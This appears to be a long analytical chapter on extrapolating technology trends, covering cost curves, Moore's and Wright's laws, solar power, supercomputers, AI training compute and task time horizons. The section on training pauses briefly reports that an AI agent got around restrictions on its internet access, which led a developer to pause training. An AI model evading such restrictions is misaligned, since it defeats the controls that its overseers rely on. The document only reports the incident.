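Few series in the M-competitions grow by a large percentage every year for decades, as technologies can. Researchers who study technological progress have tested forecasts on series that do. Most of their data are inflation-adjusted costs, so progress appears as a falling line. The usual forecast extends that line on a logarithmic scale without damping.

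### Forecasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift, a form that the fitting procedure also chose for many yearly M3 series. With y for the log of the cost, the model is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock. For solar panels μ was about −0.10, a fall of about 10 per cent a year. Shocks are permanent in this model. If a shortage of materials raises the price of panels this year, the forecast starts from the higher price and doesn't return to the old line. Earlier researchers had typically fitted one line through the whole record and treated any departure from it as temporary. Farmer and Lafond found their version more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

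To test it, they took every possible past date, estimated μ from the previous five yearly changes, and projected the cost up to 20 years ahead. For example, if a cost had fallen from 100 to 60 over those five years, the forecast for ten years later was 60 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6. They made 6,391 such forecasts for 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy, household goods and DNA sequencing. Five changes is a very short record for a 20-year forecast, but many of the series had only 15 or 20 observations, so a longer fitting period would have left few forecasts to score.

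If the model is right, the expected squared error in the log of the cost is

K² × (h + h²/m),

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past changes used to estimate μ. The h inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The h²/m comes from the error in the estimated slope, which a straight line multiplies by the horizon. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the formula) in multiples of K:

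| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

With K = 0.1 and five past changes, the formula implies that a typical 20-year forecast is wrong by a factor of about 2.7. The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed the difference to shocks that tend to be followed by others in the same direction. They added one parameter for this and chose its value to match the errors, which partly explains the good fit, although the same value had to work at all 20 horizons.

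### Did progress slow down?

Farmer and Lafond checked whether their forecasts were biased in one direction, as they would be if trends usually faded. They found no statistically significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but they had far fewer forecasts and technologies at those horizons. They didn't run a damped forecast for comparison.

This is enough to reject heavy damping as a general rule for these series. With φ = 0.8 a year, a damped forecast over 11 years includes less than four years' worth of progress. If progress had slowed that fast, the straight lines would have overshot by more than seven years' worth on average, which would be hard to miss. With φ = 0.98, the overshoot would be only about 1.2 years' worth, which the test could easily have missed.

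Another of Farmer and Lafond's results suggests that the slopes were fairly stable. When they raised the number of past changes used in each forecast from 4 to 16, the errors fell roughly as they should if the slopes never changed. If slopes had shifted often, the older data would have been misleading. A damped trend usually gives recent changes more weight, which is a disadvantage when the long-run average predicts better.

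Noise also gives little reason to damp the best-documented trends. The solar panel data contain 33 yearly changes in cost, which average −0.10 with a typical shock of 0.15. If the shocks are independent, the shrinkage formula from the discussion of noisy slopes keeps about 94 per cent of that trend. It keeps more than 99 per cent of the trend for transistors, whose cost fell much faster.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

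In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Researchers who forecast technology use "Moore's law" more broadly to mean that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, ties cost to production instead of time, with cost falling by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

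*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind and slightly worse at long horizons. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The choice of technology affected the errors about ten times as much as the choice of law. The first M-competition had found a similar pattern in business and economic data.

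The two laws nearly coincide because production tends to grow exponentially. Suppose the log of cumulative production rises by r a year and the log of cost falls by μ. Log cost then falls by μ/r for each unit rise in log production, which is Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates these rates for solar panels at 0.318 for production and 0.121 for cost, a ratio of 0.38. So the cost fell by about 23 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production, and by about 11 per cent a year. As long as production keeps growing at the same rate, the two laws give the same forecast.

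When Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law on 51 technologies, they used each technology's actual future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's law. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount. Cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out booms and slumps, so in most series it adds little information beyond the date.

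Knowing a driver adds little to a forecast while the driver itself follows a steady trend, so this near-tie doesn't show that drivers are unimportant. Nagy and colleagues acknowledged that their database had too few technologies whose production had stopped growing exponentially, which are the cases that would separate the two laws. If growth in cumulative solar production slowed from 37 per cent a year to 10.5 per cent, the fall in cost forecast by Wright's law would slow from about 11 per cent a year to about 4 per cent, while the Moore's law forecast would stay the same. A forecaster using Wright's law damps the trend by forecasting production and doesn't need to pick a φ.

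Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, preferred Wright's law partly for this reason. They noted that production of a successful technology often grows exponentially for decades until the market saturates, and that costs then improve more slowly too. But it is uncertain how far growth in production causes costs to fall. Lower costs also raise demand, so production may be partly an effect of progress, and Lafond and colleagues cite studies in which costs kept falling without much growth in production. If so, a forecast of production is a weaker guide to future costs than the fitted curve implies.

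### Growth curves and their ceilings

Some forecasters expect a technology's growth to level off, so they fit an S-curve, which requires an estimate of the ceiling. Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam compared 17 growth-curve models in *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995). They used 25 series on the spread of telephones in 15 countries, fitted each model to about 20 years of data, and scored its forecasts for the last 10 or 11 years. Two simple curves, the logistic and the Gompertz, and the local logistic, a variant that starts from the latest observation, did significantly better than more flexible versions such as the extended logistic, whose extra parameters let them follow the past more closely but made their forecasts worse.

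Ranking growth curves against one another doesn't show whether assuming a ceiling improved the forecasts. Telephones are also a favourable case for assuming one, because the number of households and businesses roughly limits demand. The cost of computing has no comparable limit that a forecaster could look up.

Without such outside knowledge, the ceiling is hard to estimate before the inflection point, because a logistic curve barely slows while its ceiling is far away. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, growth is still 99 per cent of its maximum rate. The next table takes the earlier logistic curve, which starts at 1, grows about fourfold a year at first and has a ceiling of 256, and compares it with one whose ceiling is ten times as high:

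| Year | Ceiling 256 | Ceiling 2,560 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.95 | 4.00 | 1% |
| 2 | 15.1 | 15.9 | 5% |
| 3 | 51 | 62 | 22% |
| 4 | 128 | 233 | 82% |
| 5 | 205 | 732 | 257% |

Measurement noise of 10 per cent would hide the difference between the two curves for the first two years. The difference becomes obvious around year 4, when the lower curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, and by then the forecaster has missed the start of the slowdown.

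Fitting different curves and keeping the best one doesn't solve the problem. In *Technological Forecasting* (1998), Meade and Islam collected 29 models and grouped them into three classes by when the inflection occurs. On simulated data, they found it easier to identify a class of plausible models than the single best one, so they combined forecasts. Meade had already questioned the value of long-term forecasts from such curves in *The use of growth curves in forecasting market development* (1984).

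### Solar power

The cost of solar power is the clearest case of forecasters assuming too much slowing. Way and colleagues examined climate-policy models, which combine an economy with an energy system to calculate how a climate target might be met. Nine teams of modellers had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year, and no projection reached 6 per cent. The cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year.

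The cost of solar power had been falling by about 10 per cent a year for decades, so we can also calculate what simple extrapolation would have given:

| Forecast made in 2010 | Total fall in cost by 2020 |
|---|---|
| Average of the model projections | 23% |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.8 a year | 31% |
| Straight line at 10% a year | 65% |
| Outcome | 80% |

The damped trend would have been nearly as far off as the models, and even the straight line predicted too little change. Modellers call such figures projections and don't intend them as forecasts, but governments use them to plan. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a similar result from a 2021 comparison across six energy technologies, in which expert judgement, Moore's law and Wright's law all tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

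Many of the models used Wright's law but set a floor on how low the technology's cost could fall. Without a constraint of this kind, the models would project solar installation faster than seemed physically or socially possible. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors, and Way and colleagues knew of no empirical evidence for them.

Straight-line forecasts of deployment have a more mixed record. Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar energy had grown by 42.5 per cent a year from 1983 to 2013, and total energy use by 2.6 per cent. They extended both trends from solar's share of 0.22 per cent in BP's 2014 statistical review and found that solar would supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. In the International Energy Agency's scenario for rapid growth in renewables, solar panels would in 2050 supply only 16 per cent of electricity, which is a part of total energy use. An earlier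 edition had put the figure at 11 per cent.

By 2024 solar power supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity, so the agency's scenario now looks very cautious. But the straight line was too high, implying that solar would supply nearly 6 per cent of all energy after ten years, when the real share was between 2 and 3 per cent. Damping the growth in solar's share with φ = 0.95 gives 2.7 per cent, which is about right. Heavier damping, with φ = 0.8, gives 0.7 per cent, which misses by a larger factor than the undamped forecast.

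Some of the relevant causes were visible at the time. Panel prices had risen in the years before Nagy and colleagues wrote, mainly because of material costs, and industry experts correctly expected the rise to be temporary. Nuclear output grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar output did later, and then it levelled off. Extending the output trend in 1980 would have produced a badly wrong forecast. But the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States was rising, whereas the cost of solar power was falling, which was a reason to damp the nuclear trend and leave the solar trend mostly undamped.

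### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes per second. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 66 megahertz in March 1993 to 3.06 gigahertz in November 2002, an average increase of almost 50% a year. Intel expected its Pentium 4 design to eventually reach about 10 gigahertz. But it cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version in 2004, and in late 2012 its fastest desktop processors still ran at about 4 gigahertz.

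A straight line on the log scale, fitted to the 1993 and 2002 figures, gives 162 gigahertz for 2012. A damped trend with φ = 0.8 gives 12.6 gigahertz, still three times too high. The naive forecast was the most accurate of the three. Damping with any ordinary value of φ could not have predicted such an abrupt stop, because it still adds most of a year's growth in the first year.

Damping would have worked better once the slowdown had begun. From 2002 to 2004 the top speed rose by only 11 per cent a year, to 3.8 gigahertz. Extending that rate for ten years gives about 11 gigahertz with a straight line and 5.6 with φ = 0.8. The actual top speed was about 4.4.

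The cause was visible before clock speeds stopped rising. Faster switching produces more heat, and for decades manufacturers had offset this by lowering the voltage as transistors shrank. By the early 2000s they could no longer lower it fast enough. In 2001 Intel's Patrick Gelsinger warned that, if existing trends continued, chips would within a few years produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor. His warning gave engineers a reason to expect clock speeds to stop rising, but not an exact date.

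The limit that stopped clock speed did not stop other measures of progress in the same industry. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* reports a test that fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors per processor from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the actual counts fell within the prediction intervals. Four years is a short test, and an interval can be wide enough to cover a modest slowdown, but there was no sudden stop. A forecaster deciding how much to damp therefore needed to know which limit applied to which series, because a general belief that "computer chips are reaching their limits" would have been a poor guide.

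### The TOP500 list

The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by their speed at solving a standard set of equations. The leading machine performed 59.7 billion operations per second in June 1993 and 33.9 quadrillion (33.9 petaflops) in June 2013, so the top speed almost doubled each year on average. By June 2023 the leader reached 1,194 petaflops, an average increase of about 43 per cent a year since 2013.

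| Forecast made in June 2013 | Speed of the leading machine in June 2023, in petaflops |
|---|---|
| No change | 34 |
| Damped on the log scale, φ = 0.8 a year | 360 |
| Half the trend on the log scale | 929 |
| Damped on the log scale, φ = 0.9 a year | 1,645 |
| Straight line on the log scale | 25,500 |
| Outcome | 1,194 |

This case supports damping most strongly of the three. The straight line was too high by a factor of 21, even though it followed twenty years of steady growth. That factor depends on the starting date, because a new machine had just doubled the record when the forecast began. Starting from the November 2012 list reduces it to about 10, which is still far larger than the error of either damped forecast.

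Heat and power were again part of the cause. Once clock speeds stalled, designers increased speed mainly by using more processor cores, which made the machines more expensive to buy and run. In 2008, engineers planning much faster machines already considered electricity use one of the hardest obstacles. A forecaster in 2013 therefore had good reason to expect slower growth, but no engineering reason to expect 43 per cent a year in particular. Growth continued at a slower rate because supercomputers could still gain speed from more chips, better chip designs and bigger budgets.

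### Which technologies get studied

These tests probably make straight lines look more reliable than they are for technology in general. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, which compared nine forecasting models on 25 technologies in six markets, found that Moore's law did not hold for every technology even within a single market. Way and colleagues divide technologies into a group whose costs fall exponentially and a far larger group whose inflation-adjusted costs stay roughly constant. The second group includes fossil fuels and carbon capture, whose costs have not fallen in fifty years of commercial use.

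Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol and sugar. This is reasonable for studying technologies that improve, but they applied the test to each complete record, including the years that the forecasts were supposed to predict. A technology that improved for ten years and then stalled was therefore more likely to be removed than one that kept improving. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated their analysis on random halves of the remaining 53 technologies, but this doesn't show how including the other 13 would have changed the results.

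The sources of the data add to the problem. Lafond and colleagues acknowledged that their database came from published experience curves rather than a representative sample, and researchers have more reason to publish one when costs are falling. Many of the chemical series come from a 1972 book, so they end just before the 1973 oil crisis, which sharply raised the cost of the industry's raw materials.

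Suppose 100 technologies have improved steadily for ten years, and each has a 5 per cent chance of stalling in any later year. Ten years on, about 60 are still improving. A researcher who collects only those 60 records will find that straight-line forecasts made at the halfway point were all correct, although the same forecasts would have been wrong for the other 40. Selection can also exaggerate how often trends fail, since clock speed is a well-known example because it stopped improving so suddenly. We therefore can't use a handful of famous cases to estimate how often steep trends break, which a forecaster would need to know to choose φ.

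## AI compute and what drives its growth

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform, usually counted for the training of one model. It depends on purchases of chips and electricity, so a forecaster can look up data on many of its causes.

### A trend from 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The series began with AlexNet, an image-recognition system, and ended with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. Training AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet. OpenAI estimated that AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, so AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10²³.

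Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows 11.5-fold a year. Extending that growth for nine years from AlphaGo Zero, which appeared in October 2017, gives a training run of 5.5 × 10³² operations in October 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Forecast for October 2026, made from AlphaGo Zero | Operations | Multiple of the outcome |
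|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 × 10²³ | 0.0003 |
| Damped on the log scale, φ = 0.8 a year | 7.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 |
| Half the trend on the log scale | 9.1 × 10²⁷ | 18 |
| Damped on the log scale, φ = 0.9 a year | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 220 |
| Straight line on the log scale | 5.5 × 10³² | 1.1 million |
| Largest known run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

The straight line was too high by a factor of about a million, compared with 21 for the TOP500 list. OpenAI aimed to be correct only within a factor of 2 or 3, but errors of that size can't explain the miss. Some developer may have completed a larger run without disclosing it, but a run ten times the size of Grok 4's would still leave the line about 100,000 times too high.

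The forecast with φ = 0.8 was nearly right, though partly by luck. Epoch AI estimates that the compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Extrapolating back at that rate from Grok 4, released in July 2025, gives about 2.4 × 10²³ operations in October 2020, not much more than AlphaGo Zero used. The damped forecast for that date was about 70 times too high. By the forecast's ninth year, its predicted growth had slowed to only 39 per cent a year. Record compute seems to have barely grown for about three years and then resumed growing at two-thirds of its former rate on the log scale, a pattern that no damped trend can produce.

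The same series also includes a case where damping would have made the forecast worse. OpenAI found that compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. Extending that trend from 2012 would have given a sevenfold increase by the time of AlphaGo Zero, and damping it would have given even less, but compute actually grew 300,000-fold.

OpenAI thought its trend might last several more years, but it warned that past data couldn't show how long and didn't project the trend to 2026. It attributed most of the growth to researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. The largest runs of 2018 used hardware that cost a few million dollars, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. If we start from $5 million and assume chips improve at today's rate, the cost of a run would have had to rise almost eightfold a year to sustain the trend,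 reaching the world's whole hardware budget in about six years.

Carey (2018) warned within two months that experiments growing at this pace would quickly become unaffordable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later expected growth in computing power to slow and thought better hardware and algorithms were unlikely to make up the whole difference. The cost argument justified rejecting a straight-line extrapolation, but forecasters couldn't have used it to predict that fivefold growth would remain affordable.

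### Three factors that multiply

The compute in a training run equals the dollar value of the chips, times the operations per second each dollar buys, times the length of the run. The growth factors of these three quantities multiply in the same way.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives growth of 3.5-fold a year for the cost of a training run and 1.49-fold for chip performance per dollar. These two rates alone multiply to 5.2, which matches the fivefold growth in compute. Epoch AI also estimates that runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, but this isn't an extra factor on top of cost. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's cost estimates and notes that they spread the cost of hardware over the run, so using the same chips for twice as long roughly doubles the cost. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 leaves growth of 2.5-fold a year in the value of the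 chips:

2.5 (chip spending) × 1.49 (performance per dollar) × 1.4 (length of run) = 5.2.

If chip spending starts to take twice as long to double, its yearly growth factor falls from 2.5 to the square root of 2.5, or about 1.58, while the other two growth factors stay the same.

| Change | Growth in compute per year | Total growth after five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2-fold | 3,900-fold |
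| Runs stop getting longer | 3.7-fold | 720-fold |
| Chip spending grows half as fast | 3.3-fold | 390-fold |
| Both of the above | 2.4-fold | 73-fold |
| Only the chips keep improving | 1.49-fold | 7-fold |

Halving the growth of the largest factor removes a little over a quarter of total growth on the log scale, but it lowers the five-year forecast by nine-tenths. After the change, the forecast is still a straight line on the log scale, with a slope that is lower but does not keep shrinking.

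These rates are averages over different periods, and some hide uneven progress. Chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Growth in spending may already have slowed. Poleg reports that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in March 2023, which is only about twofold a year up to July 2026.

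The largest known training run has also fallen behind the trend. At fivefold growth a year, it should have used about seven times as much compute as Grok 4 by September 2026. A lack of chips doesn't explain this. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) found that a single site could complete that many runs every month. Developers may have stopped disclosing their largest runs, or they may have used their chips differently. Transformer, an AI news publication, reported that the pattern of earlier GPT models implied about 10²⁷ operations for GPT-5's pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. OpenAI instead used less pretraining compute than for the previous model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 finding that final training runs account for a minority of developers' research compute. Total compute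 could therefore be growing fast even if the record for single runs is flat, and a forecaster has to decide which of the two matters.

### Capital, power, chips and time

A shortage of capital would normally slow growth gradually. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that investors pay for one expansion, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. Larger expansions take longer. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a very large data centre takes two to three years, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. This is close to damping on a log scale, except that growth slows as projects get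 larger rather than as time passes.

Lenders have since lent heavily for AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the project. The chipmaker Broadcom backed $30 billion of this debt. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing, at 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on the largest backed portion. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute.

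The Information took the opposite view, citing costs of up to $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity and a total that could approach $7 trillion by 2030. The evidence from completed loans seems stronger for the next year or two, but growth that depends on borrowing can stop suddenly if lenders lose confidence. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

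Limited power has mostly delayed growth in AI compute. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. But Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI posts in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, no site will be much larger until the second half of 2027, after which the record should return to its trend.

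The published figures support that expectation. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024, and doubling every seven months from there gives about 1.3 million in November 2026 and 5.2 million in January 2028. Colossus 2 is slightly ahead of this trend. Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch AI expects to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, would be three or four months behind it. A damped trend fitted during the quiet year between Colossus 2 and Hyperion would project a lasting slowdown from a gap in the construction schedule.

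Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed, in a single step after 2023. The computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. A forecaster who treated that drop as damping, with φ at about 0.5, would have expected growth of 1.6-fold the next year and 1.3-fold the year after. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The 2025 shortages were in high-bandwidth memory and in advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors, rather than in the processors. Suppliers can add such capacity within a few years, so these shortages delay growth more than they cap it. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed chips doubled between the second and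 third quarters of 2026.

A developer's compute cannot grow faster than the world's supply indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's compute grew fivefold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, its share would double every year and reach roughly 100 per cent by the end of 2028. Its growth would have to slow to the world's rate before then. The compute used for a single training run could outgrow the world's supply for longer if the developer gave the run a larger share of its chips.

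The limit on training time comes from the cost of starting early. If a run must finish on a fixed date, a run of T years has to start T years earlier, with older chips and methods. Epoch AI's median estimates are that chips improve 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, or 4.05-fold together. The value of the run is then proportional to

T × 4.05⁻ᵀ,

which is highest at T = 1/ln 4.05 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Run length would then stop contributing, and compute growth would drop from 5.2-fold to 3.7-fold a year unless developers bought more chips to compensate. Epoch AI attributes about a third of all growth since 2018 to longer runs, so the loss could be larger than these rates suggest.

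### Training pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

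None of the series in the competitions or the technology studies covers a period when a group of leading producers considered whether to hold back their own product because it might be dangerous. The past growth of compute therefore can't be used to estimate how often such pauses happen or how long they last.

Short pauses barely change the trend. If compute grows fivefold a year, a two-week pause lowers it by about 6 per cent. A six-month pause would leave it at 45 per cent of the old trend on every later date, provided that growth resumed at the old rate. The loss could be smaller, because chip deliveries would continue during the pause and the developer could then train on a larger stock. An agreement without an end date would stop growth suddenly. Forecasting any of these requires judgement about politics and safety incidents, which no choice of φ can replace.

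### A model of slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect task time horizons. A task time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The evaluation organisation METR found that the horizon for a 50 per cent success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

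Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A. They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute E:

horizon = F(A × C)

growth rate of A ∝ Eλ / Aβ, where λ and β are exponents.

Dividing by a power of A means that new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. For A to grow steadily, Aβ has to rise as fast as Eλ, so A grows λ/β times as fast as E on the log scale. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research compute. This gives

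growth of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute,

where ε is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1 per cent more training compute with the same algorithms. Since the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates in the past, ε must have been constant too. They estimate ε at 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, which makes the horizon grow about 0.89 times as fast as compute. If compute growth halves, the horizon's growth halves, and a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen.

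Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether ε is constant. The models within each family differ in size but were trained with the same algorithms. A single slope for both families explained 91 per cent of the within-family variation in log horizon, and 95 per cent after adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues did not consider the test decisive.

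The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which compute growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. It puts a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, while simple extrapolation puts it in 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years.

The slowdown delays the harder milestone more because more of the growth it requires comes after the slowdown starts. Suppose that growth falls to a third of its old rate on a certain date. A milestone that was due one year after that date now takes three years and arrives two years late, while one that was due three years after it takes nine and arrives six years late. The delay therefore depends heavily on when the slowdown starts. If it started a year later, the second milestone would arrive two years earlier.

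Diminishing returns to compute would make the delays longer. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed ε to fall as compute rises, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability grew from two years to seven. This assumption also fitted the two model families slightly better.

### Software progress and AI-assisted research

The model assumes that there can be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. It has large effects even without a singularity, because it makes algorithmic progress slow whenever compute growth slows. If algorithms instead kept improving at their old rate, a cut in compute growth to a third of its previous rate would reduce the horizon's growth only to about two-thirds of its previous rate, because algorithms account for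 almost half of the horizon's past growth when λ/β is 0.95. The milestone due three years after the slowdown would then be about a year and a half late instead of six years late.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which algorithmic progress depends on researchers as well as compute. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. This version assumes the researchers are human. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the same estimates imply that research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep the horizon on trend. No developer could hire people that fast, but AI systems might supply the labour.

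There is some evidence that the use of AI in research has begun to speed up AI progress. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that 80 per cent of the acceleration came from the use of AI in research.

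This counts against strict proportionality between compute and capability, since one changed pace without the other. It is less clear how much of a slowdown AI assistance could offset. The evidence comes from one company and from an index of easily checked tasks, which may overstate real progress. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. Employees estimated that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next twelve months, but said it was not confident in that conclusion either.

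AI assistance also needs compute. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. If chips became scarce, developers would have to divide them among these agents, experiments, training and paying customers. Software can let the same chips run more agents. In Epoch AI's November data, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. So compute growth and research progress are linked, but less tightly than the model assumes.

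### A dated slowdown and a fitted φ

Fitting φ to leading language models' compute since 2020 would probably give a value near 1, because growth has been steady. But the causes of that growth give reasons to expect it to slow, and the fit doesn't account for them. The next table compares the two approaches over five years. In the first three rows, compute grows 5.2-fold a year until the slowdown and 2.4-fold a year afterwards, as it would if runs stopped getting longer and chip spending grew half as fast.

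| Forecast | Total growth after five years |
|---|---|
| Slowdown after one year | 160-fold |
| Slowdown after two years | 360-fold |
| Slowdown after three years | 790-fold |
| Damped on the log scale, φ = 0.8 a year | 85-fold |
| Damped on the log scale, φ = 0.98 a year | 2,400-fold |
| No damping | 3,900-fold |

Getting the date wrong by a year changes the forecast by a factor of 2.2, while varying φ across its usual range changes it by a factor of 28. The forecaster can also check the dated version early. If training runs are still getting longer in 2028, or lenders are still financing larger projects, part of the expected slowdown hasn't happened and the forecast should go up.

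But the first three rows look more precise than they are, because they all assume that chip spending will grow exactly half as fast. A wrong belief about what causes a trend can lead to a larger forecast error than a badly chosen φ, as it did when climate modellers assumed a minimum cost for solar power.

The seven-year delay has the same weakness, because it depends on spending projections that OpenAI made by September 2025. The industry's finances have changed quickly since then. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Whitfill and colleagues released a web tool that projects the time horizon from any assumed path of compute, so a forecaster can replace OpenAI's figures with newer ones and see how much of the delay remains.

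## AI benchmark scores and task time horizons

Compute is an input to AI development, but most AI forecasts are about capability, which is harder to measure. Forecasters mainly measure it with percentage scores on benchmarks, indices that combine many benchmarks, and METR's task time horizons. Damping means something different for each measure, because their scales differ and only the percentage scores have a fixed ceiling.

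### Percentage scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. The score can't pass 100 per cent, so its growth must slow near the top even if models keep improving at the same pace.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes this precise. In a common version, a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

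1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose every question has a = 1 and b = 0, and ability rises by 1.5 every year:

| Year | Ability | Score | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 4.7% | – |
| 1 | −1.5 | 18.2% | 13.5 points |
| 2 | 0 | 50.0% | 31.8 points |
| 3 | 1.5 | 81.8% | 31.8 points |
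| 4 | 3.0 | 95.3% | 13.5 points |
| 5 | 4.5 | 98.9% | 3.6 points |

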